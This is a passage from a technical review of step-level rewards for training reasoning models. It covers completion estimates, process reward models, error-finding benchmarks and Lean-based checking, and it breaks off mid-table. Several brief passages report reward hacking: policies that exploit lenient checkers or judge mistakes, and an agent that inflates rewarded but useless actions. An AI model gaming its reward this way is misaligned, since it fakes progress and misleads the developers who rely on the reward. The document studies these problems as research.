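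The quality of the labels also depends on the completer. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the questions did much worse. The researchers conclude that the completer should train on the questions first. But a completer that remembers an answer may give it regardless of the partial solution.

### Completions during training

*Math-Shepherd* labelled its steps once, with a fixed completer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) ran completions throughout reinforcement learning and used the current policy as the completer, so the estimates changed as the policy improved. This method, which was built for mathematics, did poorly on the puzzles in the previous section.

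VinePPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. VinePPO drops the value network and instead estimates the reward by running nine completions from each step boundary. For every step before the last, the advantage is the change in this estimate over the step, which is progress as defined earlier.

Every token in the step gets this advantage. The completions only supply the estimates, and the policy doesn't train on them. The method must be able to return to any earlier state, which is easy when the state is only text but impossible in many other environments.

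To test the estimates' accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 completions from each state and treated the average as the true value. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of that value 70% to 90% of the time. The value network improved to only 65%, although it looked well trained by a standard measure. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and tested whether each method could pick the best. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance, while VinePPO was consistently accurate.

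Those figures seem too good for nine completions. Nine completions can't estimate a true value of 0.5 to within 0.05, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most states probably had values close to 0 or 1, where a few completions nearly always agree. This fits the team's finding that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. In their main example, one step contains the key insight, and the model always finishes correctly after it.

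VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several other methods on grade-school and MATH problems, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. Raising the number of completions from one to three to nine improved accuracy, but training was usable even with one. A single completion gives a very poor estimate of a state's value, but the estimate is unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel over many updates.

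### How much noise a few completions leave

Judging one particular step is much harder than improving the average update. If the true chances of success before and after a step are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

When both chances are near 50% and N = 8 completions from each state, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.5/8) = 0.25. A step that raises the chance from 45% to 55% would then appear to lower it about a quarter of the time. For a gain of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 200 completions from each state, or about 3,000 for a trace cut at 15 points.

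The noise is much smaller when the chance of success is near 0% or 100%. If the chance is 98% both before and after a step, eight completions from each point estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.07. The method is therefore least reliable on problems of medium difficulty, which are the ones developers prefer for training.

An error in one estimate also shifts the credit for two neighboring steps in opposite directions. If the estimate after step 2 is 0.2 too high, step 2 gets 0.2 too much credit and step 3 gets 0.2 too little. In a single trace, a lucky batch of completions therefore looks the same as a good step followed by a bad one.

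Recent methods still have these problems. *ProcessThinker* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about video, scoring each step by how often completions from it succeed. It reports improvements on four benchmarks, but lists as limitations the noise, the computation needed to complete every step several times, and the method's sensitivity to where steps begin and end.

### Forcing an answer at every cut

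Completing a long reasoning trace can take thousands of tokens each time. Making the model stop reasoning and answer immediately uses fewer tokens. Chuhuai Yue and colleagues at Meituan did this in their 2025 paper *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* to reduce overthinking, in which a model uses many tokens on steps that don't help. In their example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called DeepScaleR used 8,734 tokens on one problem. It repeatedly recounted the integers from −500 to −1, sometimes getting 499, and finally answered 500 when the right answer was 501.

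The algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes a complete trace. A program skips the opening, which usually restates the problem, and looks for marker words such as "however", "so" and "wait". It cuts at the start of the sentence containing the word and keeps cuts at least 100 tokens apart. A trace usually yields 10 to 20 partial traces.
2. At each cut, the program adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The model then has to answer, in at most 768 tokens. It does this five times, and the share of right answers is the accuracy at that cut.
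3. Each step earns the accuracy after it minus the accuracy before it.
4. If that difference is zero, the program looks up to four steps ahead for the next change. The step receives that change multiplied by 0.7 for each step of distance.
5. The program adds rewards for the final answer and the format at the end of the trace, and PPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy.

The table applies the third rule to the algebra problem from the section on choosing steps. The accuracies for forced answers are invented, as were the earlier chances of success, which assumed that the model could keep reasoning. (Five answers can give only multiples of 0.2, so the values here would take ten.)

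| Step | Result | Accuracy if forced to answer | Step reward | Chance if allowed to reason on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 3x − 12 + 5 = 2x + 7 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 3x − 17 = 2x + 7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | x = 24 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 65 ≠ 55, so 3x − 7 = 2x + 7 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 5 | x = 14 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

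The mistake in step 2 gets the largest penalty, and the correction in step 4 gets the largest reward, even though the first-error rule would mark that step as wrong. The five rewards add up to 0.5, the total rise in accuracy, and steps that leave the accuracy unchanged add nothing.

Forcing an immediate answer tests what the trace already contains, while allowing further reasoning tests whether the model can recover from a mistake. After step 3, the trace gives x = 24, so a model that has to answer immediately will almost always output 24. A model that can continue may substitute 24 into the equation, which would expose the mistake. The two tests still overlap somewhat, because the 768 tokens allowed for a forced answer leave room for a short calculation.

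Forcing an immediate answer can also give too little credit to useful early steps. On a hard problem, the model may find the right approach early but need several more steps to get a number. The accuracy of forced answers then stays at zero until the end, whereas letting the model continue reasoning would show the benefit of the approach immediately.

The backward passing in the fourth rule is meant to correct this. Suppose the accuracy starts at 0.2, stays there for two steps and then jumps to 0.8. The plain differences are 0, 0 and +0.6. With backward passing, the rewards become:

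- **Step 1:** 0.6 × 0.7² = +0.29
- **Step 2:** 0.6 × 0.7 = +0.42
- **Step 3:** +0.6

This is reasonable if the first two steps prepared the third, but the rule treats drops in accuracy the same way. If the accuracy had instead started at 0.8, stayed there for two steps and then dropped to 0.2, the first two steps would get −0.29 and −0.42, even if they had nothing to do with the mistake.

Noise makes this worse because the program treats any measured change as real. If the true accuracy is 50% both before and after a step, two sets of five answers give the same score only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the step gets a reward or penalty of at least 0.2 despite changing nothing, and some of that may pass back to earlier steps.

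### Shorter traces, about the same accuracy

Yue and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table shows its results on the AIME 2024 competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.8% | 12,605 |
| PPO without step rewards | 29.0% | 11,111 |
| Step rewards, no backward passing | 28.8% | 8,638 |
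| **Step rewards with backward passing** | **29.2%** | **7,065** |
| The same, with a length penalty | 28.6% | 7,533 |

The main benefit was shorter traces, which shrank by 44%. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, or about four more right answers in 960 attempts, which is too few to show that the model got better at solving problems. On MATH problems, length fell from 4,960 to 2,400 tokens, and accuracy went from 82.4% to 82.2%.

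Stronger models lost a little accuracy. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.1% to 51.8% while its traces shrank from 10,529 to 6,675 tokens. DeepScaleR, which had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, fell from 40.7% to 39.2%.

Other ways of shortening traces often reduced accuracy more. ThinkPrune, which trains a model under a token limit, shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces to almost the same length, 7,085 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 26.7%. Step rewards therefore seem better at removing unnecessary text.

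It isn't obvious why these rewards shorten traces, because a useless step gets zero rather than a penalty. One plausible reason is that once every forced answer is right, another "wait" can't raise the accuracy, so it can't earn a positive reward. If a later step then lowers the accuracy, backward passing also penalizes up to four idle steps before it. This would help explain why traces were about 1,600 tokens longer without backward passing.

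The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to look for overthinking in the models' answers to 500 MATH problems. It flagged 312 answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model before training and 126 afterwards. For DeepScaleR, the number fell from 279 to 132. However, the researchers had instructed the judge to consider whether a solution used a disproportionate number of tokens, so shorter answers would probably get fewer flags even if their steps were no better. Yue and colleagues compared the judge's flags with their own hand annotations of 50 answers and warn that the judge provides only rough statistics.

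Sampling five short answers at each of 10 to 20 cuts adds 50 to 100 answers per trace. A training step took about 20 minutes on eight A100 processors, and the team chose five answers per cut largely for speed.

### Reading the probability of the right answer

Since the developer already knows the answer, the program can also measure how likely the model is to give it, without sampling anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, insert the correct answer $y^*$ at each cut and read the probability that the model assigns to it. For a problem $x$ and the first $k$ segments of a trace, $z_{\le k}$, the progress made by segment $k$ is

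$$\Delta C_k = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k-1})$$

A given trace always produces the same values, so there is no sampling noise. For each segment, the method multiplies the change in the probability of the right answer by 1.2 and adds the result to the trace's outcome advantage, which is the reward minus the group average. If one of four traces succeeds, each failed trace has an advantage of −0.25. A segment in a failed trace that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.3 gets −0.25 + 0.36 = +0.11. The update makes this useful segment more likely, whereas plain GRPO would make it less likely.

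Wang and colleagues trained on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| GRPO with a trained PRM | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| **GRPO with answer probabilities** | **43.6%** | **52.3%** |

The smaller model's traces were also 11% shorter than with plain GRPO, and the larger model's were 14% shorter. The advantage over the PRM is clear for the smaller model but only 0.3 points for the larger. On AIME 2024, the smaller model did worse than with GRPO (15.0% against 18.3%), a difference of about four answers in 120 attempts.

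The final answer still needs to be checked, because the probability signal can reward a trace for getting closer to the correct answer even if the trace ends with a different one. On MATH problems, the outcome reward alone gave 68.8% accuracy, the probability signal alone 50.1%, and both together 72.0%.

The probability a model assigns to an answer applies only to that exact string, so a model that assigns a high probability to "1/2" may assign a low one to "0.5". Sampling avoids this problem because a program can check the sampled answers and treat the two as equal.

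*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses logarithms of the probability, averaged over the tokens of the answer so that long answers don't score lower merely because of their length. It calls its reward marginal information gain. If $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability after step $k$ and $h_{k-1}$ is the highest value reached before that step, the reward is

$$g_k = \max(0,\; \ell_k - h_{k-1})$$

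A step earns a reward only if it raises the model's confidence to a new high. This prevents a policy from collecting rewards by lowering its confidence and then restoring it. In the algebra example, if "14" is a single token and the forced-answer accuracies are its probabilities, steps 1 to 5 would earn 0.18, 0, 0, 0.29 and 0.22. The mistake receives no penalty, and the correction earns a reward only for the part of its gain above the earlier high of 0.6.

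But the method doesn't use these scores to credit individual steps. It adds them up for each trace, compares the totals within the group and gives every reasoning token in a trace the same advantage. Each total equals the highest confidence the trace reached minus the starting confidence, and the starting confidence is the same for every trace on that problem. This part of the reward therefore compares traces only by their highest confidence, so a trace that finds the right answer and then abandons it still gets full credit. A separate outcome reward has to penalize the wrong final answer. The researchers report higher accuracy than GRPO on text and image problems, but they also fine-tuned the model on its own correct traces, so the gain may not come from the step scores.

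### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur and colleagues, whose definition of progress appeared earlier, propose a different change. They measure progress by how much a step helps a second model, called the prover, finish the problem.

When the policy completes its own traces, as in VinePPO, the change in value across a step estimates the advantage that ordinary policy-gradient training already follows on average. Better estimates make the updates less noisy but don't change their average direction. Completions from a second model can show that a step is useful before the policy can exploit it.

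Suppose a substitution raises the policy's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but raises another model's chance from 30% to 60%. By the formula above, separating the gain from zero by two standard errors would take about 1,200 completions from each state with the policy, but about 20 with the other model.

Setlur and colleagues argue that the second model can help even if it is weaker than the policy, as long as its chance of success changes with the steps the policy takes. But the policy may not be able to use what helps the second model. For example, a substitution that only the second model can continue from would earn a reward without bringing the policy any closer to an answer.

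### Useful steps and true steps

The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong step can be followed by a right answer. In the face-mask problem from the first section, completions from the false statement about days would probably reach the right answer too, so the statement would get a high value. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* similarly criticizes PRMs trained only on final answers. Some spread the final verdict evenly over the steps and others try to estimate each step's effect on the outcome, but neither kind bases credit on whether the step is correct.

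The opposite error is also possible. A model that is good at algebra but poor at geometry may be less likely to solve the problem after a correct geometric construction than before it, so the construction would get a penalty. In both cases, the estimate measures how useful the step is to one particular model.

Usefulness and truth overlap, but it is hard to know by how much. The 86% agreement in *Math-Shepherd* means that about one label in seven was wrong, even on grade-school problems. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) measured how much each step adds to the log-probability of the answer, and found that steps adding little tended to be ones people had marked as incorrect.

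Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared their signal with human labels from PRM800K, using six answers to each of 100 questions and leaving out neutral steps. For five models, precision was between 0.74 and 0.77, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of target steps found, was between 0.75 and 0.80. They take this as evidence that the signal is a reliable guide to correctness. But 73.1% of all steps in that dataset are correct. If the sample was similar and the scores refer to finding correct steps, accepting every step would give a precision of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.84. In that case, a developer could learn very little from the probabilities about which steps are correct.

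Running more completions measures more precisely how often the model gets the right answer despite a false step, but it doesn't reveal that the step is false. This is a serious limitation when people will rely on the reasoning itself.

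## Judging steps that no program can decide

Completion estimates can't show that a step is true, and they require a known answer, which a written proof doesn't have. For written proofs, developers either have a language model judge each step or translate the step into a formal statement and give it to a prover.

### Why ordinary reasoning is hard to check

A line of algebra is right or wrong, but a paragraph of reasoning often isn't so simple:

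- A step can leave out a premise. In a group-theory proof from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the model states that yxy⁻¹ = x. This is true only if x and y commute, and the proof gives no reason to think they do.
- A step can make several claims. "Since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8 and therefore by 16" contains a true claim and a false one, but gets a single verdict.
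- A step can be a plan. "Let's try induction on n" may be a good or bad idea, but it isn't true or false.
- The error can be something missing. Another *LeanPRM* proof has to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. Its 19th step defines S as the sum of some coefficients, and then the proof stops. The dataset marks that step as incorrect, although the definition itself is fine.
- A step can depend on distant context. Dividing by x − 2 in step 30 is valid only if an earlier step has ruled out x = 2.

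Experts find such judgements difficult too. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by language models. Three experts read each solution, and the researchers added up to two more experts until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Among those they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems (Omni-MATH), even with reference solutions.

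The remaining 3,400 solutions became a widely used test of error finding. In one of them, a model looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. A judge has to name that step. For an error-free solution, it has to answer that there is no error. The score combines the two abilities:

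$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{err}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the exact first error, and $a_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of error-free solutions it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 0. One PRM accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the first errors, so it scored 7.7 out of 100.

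### Where a PRM's labels come from

The labels for training a PRM can come from people, from completion estimates or from a stronger model's verdicts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared all three in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with completions and once with the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter language model, and took the human labels from PRM800K. They then tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight solutions, using seven sets of problems, and on finding errors in ProcessBench.

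| Source of labels | Solutions | Accuracy of chosen solutions | ProcessBench average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Stronger model's verdicts | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

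On the new data, completion labels gave the best PRM for choosing solutions and the worst for finding errors. None of the four PRMs chose solutions better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The comparison between completion labels and the stronger model's labels is the cleanest, because nothing else differed. The human labels covered different solutions, which may account for some of their advantage.

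Completion labels did well on grade-school problems and badly on hard ones, probably because correct answers to hard problems more often come from wrong reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that ended correctly, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Testing a PRM by having it choose among finished solutions does not reveal this weakness, because the test counts only final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues separately examined the ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of them, while the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Several openly available PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they worked much like outcome reward models.

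The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the completions and the stronger model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the stronger model's verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

Before filtering, labels of 0 or 1 did about as well as labels giving the share of successful completions, but after filtering, the 0-or-1 labels did much better. On a hard problem, a correct step may get a label of only 0.3 because the model usually makes a mistake later, and a PRM trained on such labels learns to give correct steps low scores.

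Later research also found completion labels weak for this purpose. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on them averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench.

### How well current judges find errors

The table below combines ProcessBench results from several papers. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that write an analysis of each step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a model that returns only probabilities. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested several commercial models in October 2026. The prompts and scoring details differ, so small gaps between scores mean little.

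| Judge | How it judges | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Score, trained on completion labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | Score, trained on filtered labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Written reasoning, no special training | 74.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B | Written reasoning, trained as a judge | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | Written reasoning, trained as a judge | 75.8 |
| FxAI-DM, 26B | Probability, no training on step labels | 77.0 |
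| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 72B | Score, trained on filtered labels | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning, prompted | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | Written reasoning, trained as a judge | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written reasoning, prompted | 84.9 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Written reasoning, prompted | 87.9 |

Models that write out their reasoning judge steps well even without special training. Qwen3-4B matched GenPRM, a larger model trained specifically for this task. Training Qwen3-4B on PRM800K's human labels added almost nine points, so those old labels are still useful.

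Oddly, o1-mini still has the highest score, although the 2026 models are far better at mathematics. Different prompts may explain some of this. Another possible reason is that judges and annotators disagree about when a missing justification counts as an error. If so, further gains on this test may mostly reflect closer agreement with its annotators.

The trained Qwen3-4B scores close to Claude Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench, but that result overstates how well it judges harder proofs. On Hard2Verify, which has open-ended problems, its balanced accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 81.0% to 86.0% for the four commercial models. Balanced accuracy gives correct and incorrect proofs equal weight.

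Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built another test, *PRMBench*, by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct PRM800K solutions. It has 6,216 cases in nine categories, including circular reasoning, missing conditions and contradictions between steps. The main score averages two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and one for correct steps. People scored 83.8, and the best model at the time scored 68.8. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported 74.6 for their 14-billion-parameter judge.

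That judge's training data included PRM800K, which is also the source of the test. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from this comparison for that reason. The overlap probably had little effect here, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before the training stage that used PRM800K and 73.9 after it.

PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained to recognize correct steps may well accept it. The openly available PRMs in Song and colleagues' test averaged only 50.5 in this category. A low overall score therefore doesn't always mean that a PRM misses false statements.

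Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a stricter measure on the same cases, the share in which a judge identifies the exact first error. The four commercial models scored between 47.1% and 48.6%. Even strong models, then, often fail to find where an argument goes wrong, though these figures aren't comparable with the 74.6 above.

The quality of judging also varies outside mathematics. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and a PRM trained for medicine scored 56.1%. The PRM caught 83.8% of wrong steps but also rejected many correct ones. Such false alarms may help explain why a medical PRM lowered accuracy in the risk-of-bias experiment described earlier.

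### Judges that write an analysis first

GenPRM and ThinkPRM, both from 2025, write out an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. This lets them redo a calculation or look for a counterexample, but it takes much more computation than giving a score directly. According to Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, both analyse each step without using their verdicts on earlier steps.

GPRM gives the judge those earlier verdicts and also the rest of the trace. For each step, the judge writes four short checks:

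1. whether the step is consistent with what came before
2. whether later steps use it sensibly
3. whether its own logic and arithmetic are right
4. whether it still serves the original problem

The model then marks the step correct or incorrect and adds the verdict to the record for the next step. To train it, the researchers inserted errors into correct solutions and had a stronger model write analyses for it to imitate. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult cases.

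Seeing the later steps reduced how often the judge named the wrong step as the first error, from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%. Many of the mistakes it made without them involved detours that looked wrong at first but turned out to be useful. Showing the judge later steps could therefore help with the self-correcting traces discussed earlier, but it may also lead the judge to excuse a real mistake because a later step repairs it.

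The judge needs a finished trace, which reinforcement learning normally provides. To choose between possible next steps while the model is still writing, a developer first has to have the model complete the solution from each one.

Training such a judge requires a reward that it can't earn by giving every step the same label. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the following reward for proofs that contain an error:

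$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

$R_c$ is the share of correct steps the judge accepts, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps it rejects, and $v$ is 1 if its verdict on the whole proof is right. Suppose a proof has six steps and the last two are incorrect. A judge that rejects only step 6 receives a reward of 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it rejects every step, $R_c$ is 0 and the reward falls to 0.3. If it accepts every step, the reward is 0.

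For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek trained a checker to judge proofs written in ordinary language and used its judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning for the model that writes the proofs. This method doesn't need a final answer to check, but the proof-writing model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

### One yes-or-no question per step

A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no explanation, so it is much faster than a judge that writes one. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., November 2026) introduced DM-PRM, a method that uses a decision model to reward an agent's individual actions.

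The decision model, Jev 1.13, reads the task and a log of everything the agent did. For each step, it answers whether that step made progress towards completing the task. If $p_k$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$, the step's credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of traces for that task. The method multiplies this credit by a fixed weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage.

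In ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, picking something up had an average probability of 0.37 at the start of training. Actions with no effect averaged 0.06, and all steps together averaged 0.15. If the standard deviation is 0.2, picking something up gets a credit of +1.1 and an action with no effect gets −0.45. These credits are available even when every trace in the group fails, as happened in 9 of the first 16 groups.

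In WebShop, the simulated shop, the same formula would have trained the agent to browse without buying. The untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so buying averaged 0.08 while searching averaged 0.46. Compared with the overall mean of 0.20, every search would look good and almost every purchase bad. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases.

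The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with each of several methods. One of them, GraphGPO, already gives credit to individual steps by comparing traces that pass through the same states.

| Training | Household, familiar rooms | Household, new rooms | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
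| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

GraphGPO achieves most of the large improvement over GRPO using only final outcomes. Adding the decision model to GraphGPO raises the scores by 2 to 6 points. The decision model's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on different traces reaching the same state.

Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 for a full household run. These runs finished sooner than GRPO's because the agent learned to complete tasks in fewer steps.

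Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 updates, the agent completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Looking around and checking the inventory both satisfied the rule, so the agent did both more often. The program applied the rule correctly, but the rule didn't measure whether an action helped complete the task. Each of these results comes from a single run.

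The method needs more human guidance than the phrase "general-purpose" suggests. The question for household tasks lists what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched or picking up an object the task needs. The log given to the decision model also includes whether the agent succeeded, but Fan and colleagues found that the type of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, so the scores didn't merely repeat the result. They tested only two simulated environments and one small agent. Jev is closed, and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) notes that its maker hasn't disclosed which language model it is based on.

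Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own company's decision model on written mathematics by having it identify the step that contained the first error in a solution. To check its choices on 800 failed solutions, they had the model that wrote the solutions try again from just before and just after the step the decision model had identified. The success rate was 13.3% from before that step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The decision model was therefore finding steps that made the problem harder to solve.

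They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on difficult problems. Its accuracy on a separate set of 500 MATH problems was 75.3% when the reward used only the known answers. Giving failed solutions partial credit for the steps before the first error raised it to 75.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike in the household tasks, finding the errors did not clearly improve the solver.

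### Translating steps for a prover

A developer can translate a step into formal language and have a program check it instead of trusting a model's verdict. For example, "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" becomes the statement that for every integer n divisible by 2, n² is divisible by 4. If a prover finds a proof, the formal statement is true. If it finds none, the statement may be false or too hard for that prover.

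*Safe*, a 2025 method, translates each step of a natural-language solution into Lean, checks it there, and uses the results to score the solution. Because it doesn't train a judge, it has to translate and check the steps of every new solution.

*FoVer*, also from 2025, uses formal tools only to make training data. It starts with reasoning that is already in formal language, so nobody has to translate it. Z3, which tests whether logical conditions can all hold together, and the proof assistant Isabelle label the steps. *FoVer* then trains a PRM on those labels and tests it on ordinary reasoning, so the PRM has to apply what it learned to a different kind of text.

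*LeanPRM* trains on ordinary-language proofs instead. Claude models wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a piece of Lean code, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then checked the code, and the first failure determined where the sentences were labelled as becoming incorrect. Another model call tried to separate mathematical mistakes from coding mistakes. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

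A judge trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K in four of five tests. On human-graded olympiad proofs, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the PRM800K judge. It lost on ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 and the PRM800K judge scored 83.0. When choosing one of 16 olympiad proofs, it did only modestly better than chance, picking a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

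The weak point of translation is that the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the step. Suppose the step is "3 is the only solution" and the translation is "3 is a solution." A prover can confirm the translation even if there are other solutions, so a false step can pass. A correct step can also fail because its formal version is stronger than the original or because the code is faulty.

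One of *LeanPRM*'s examples seems to contain such a mismatch. The theorem concerns 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25. The proof sorts numbers into 512 types so that the product of any two numbers of the same type is a square. Step 5 is the claim that any n numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose members share a type. Lean rejected the code for this step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the argument doesn't justify the count.

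The sentence looks sound, however. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a type, so one can keep removing pairs until at most 512 numbers are left. The formal version makes a different claim, because it identifies each pair by the square root of its product. Two pairs can share a root, so counting roots can give a smaller number than counting pairs. For example, 4 × 9 and 2 × 18 both equal 6². The written proof starts counting roots only in step 6, which is the first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged. The benchmark marks both models wrong for not flagging step 5.

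The researchers' own audit suggests that such cases aren't rare. They asked Claude Opus 5 to review 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then excluded the kinds of failure that came mostly from the Lean code. In the two largest remaining categories, the reviewer still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps correct and justified. The reviewer can be wrong too, but on this evidence Lean's acceptances are much more reliable labels than its rejections.

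### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned rewards

DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model, published in January 2025, without a PRM. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, it avoided neural reward models because of reward hacking and cost.

Cost is now a weaker objection to using a judge. A judge that writes long analyses is still expensive, but Fan and colleagues scored every step of every trace for a small fraction of their training budget. Their agent was tiny, though, and the cost grows with the number and length of the traces.

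There is less evidence against the argument about hacking. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a model with their judge's estimate of whether the final answer was right, and found no sign of hacking in 100 updates. But the run was short, the model was small, and the reward was for whole answers. Large-scale training gives a policy far more opportunities to find a judge's mistakes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models exploited checkers that were too generous, while overly strict ones only weakened the training signal. Developers may therefore be able to make a judge safer by making it stricter.

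DeepSeek later returned to learned judges. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses one for written proofs, and for DeepSeek-V4 the company uses a model that grades answers against written criteria. The decision about R1 still looks reasonable for problems with answers that a program can check, which made up much of R1's training. Written proofs have no such answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results are consistent with this view. On ordinary MATH problems, training with their judge worked about as well as training with the known answers (76.8% against 76.9%), but on the hardest problems the judge did slightly worse because it was too confident in wrong answers.

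### Exact checkers, completion estimates and PRMs compared

A developer can often combine these methods, for example by checking calculations with a program and leaving the remaining sentences to a judge. Zhang's survey treats PRMs and other judges as stand-ins for real credit unless someone has calibrated them against completions or experiments that change a step and measure the result. In the table, "PRM" includes decision models and judges that write an analysis.

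| | Exact checker | Completion estimate | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Formal proofs, small puzzles, calculations and tasks with stored intermediate answers | Problems with a checkable final answer, if the model can restart from each step | Any reasoning or log that a model can read |
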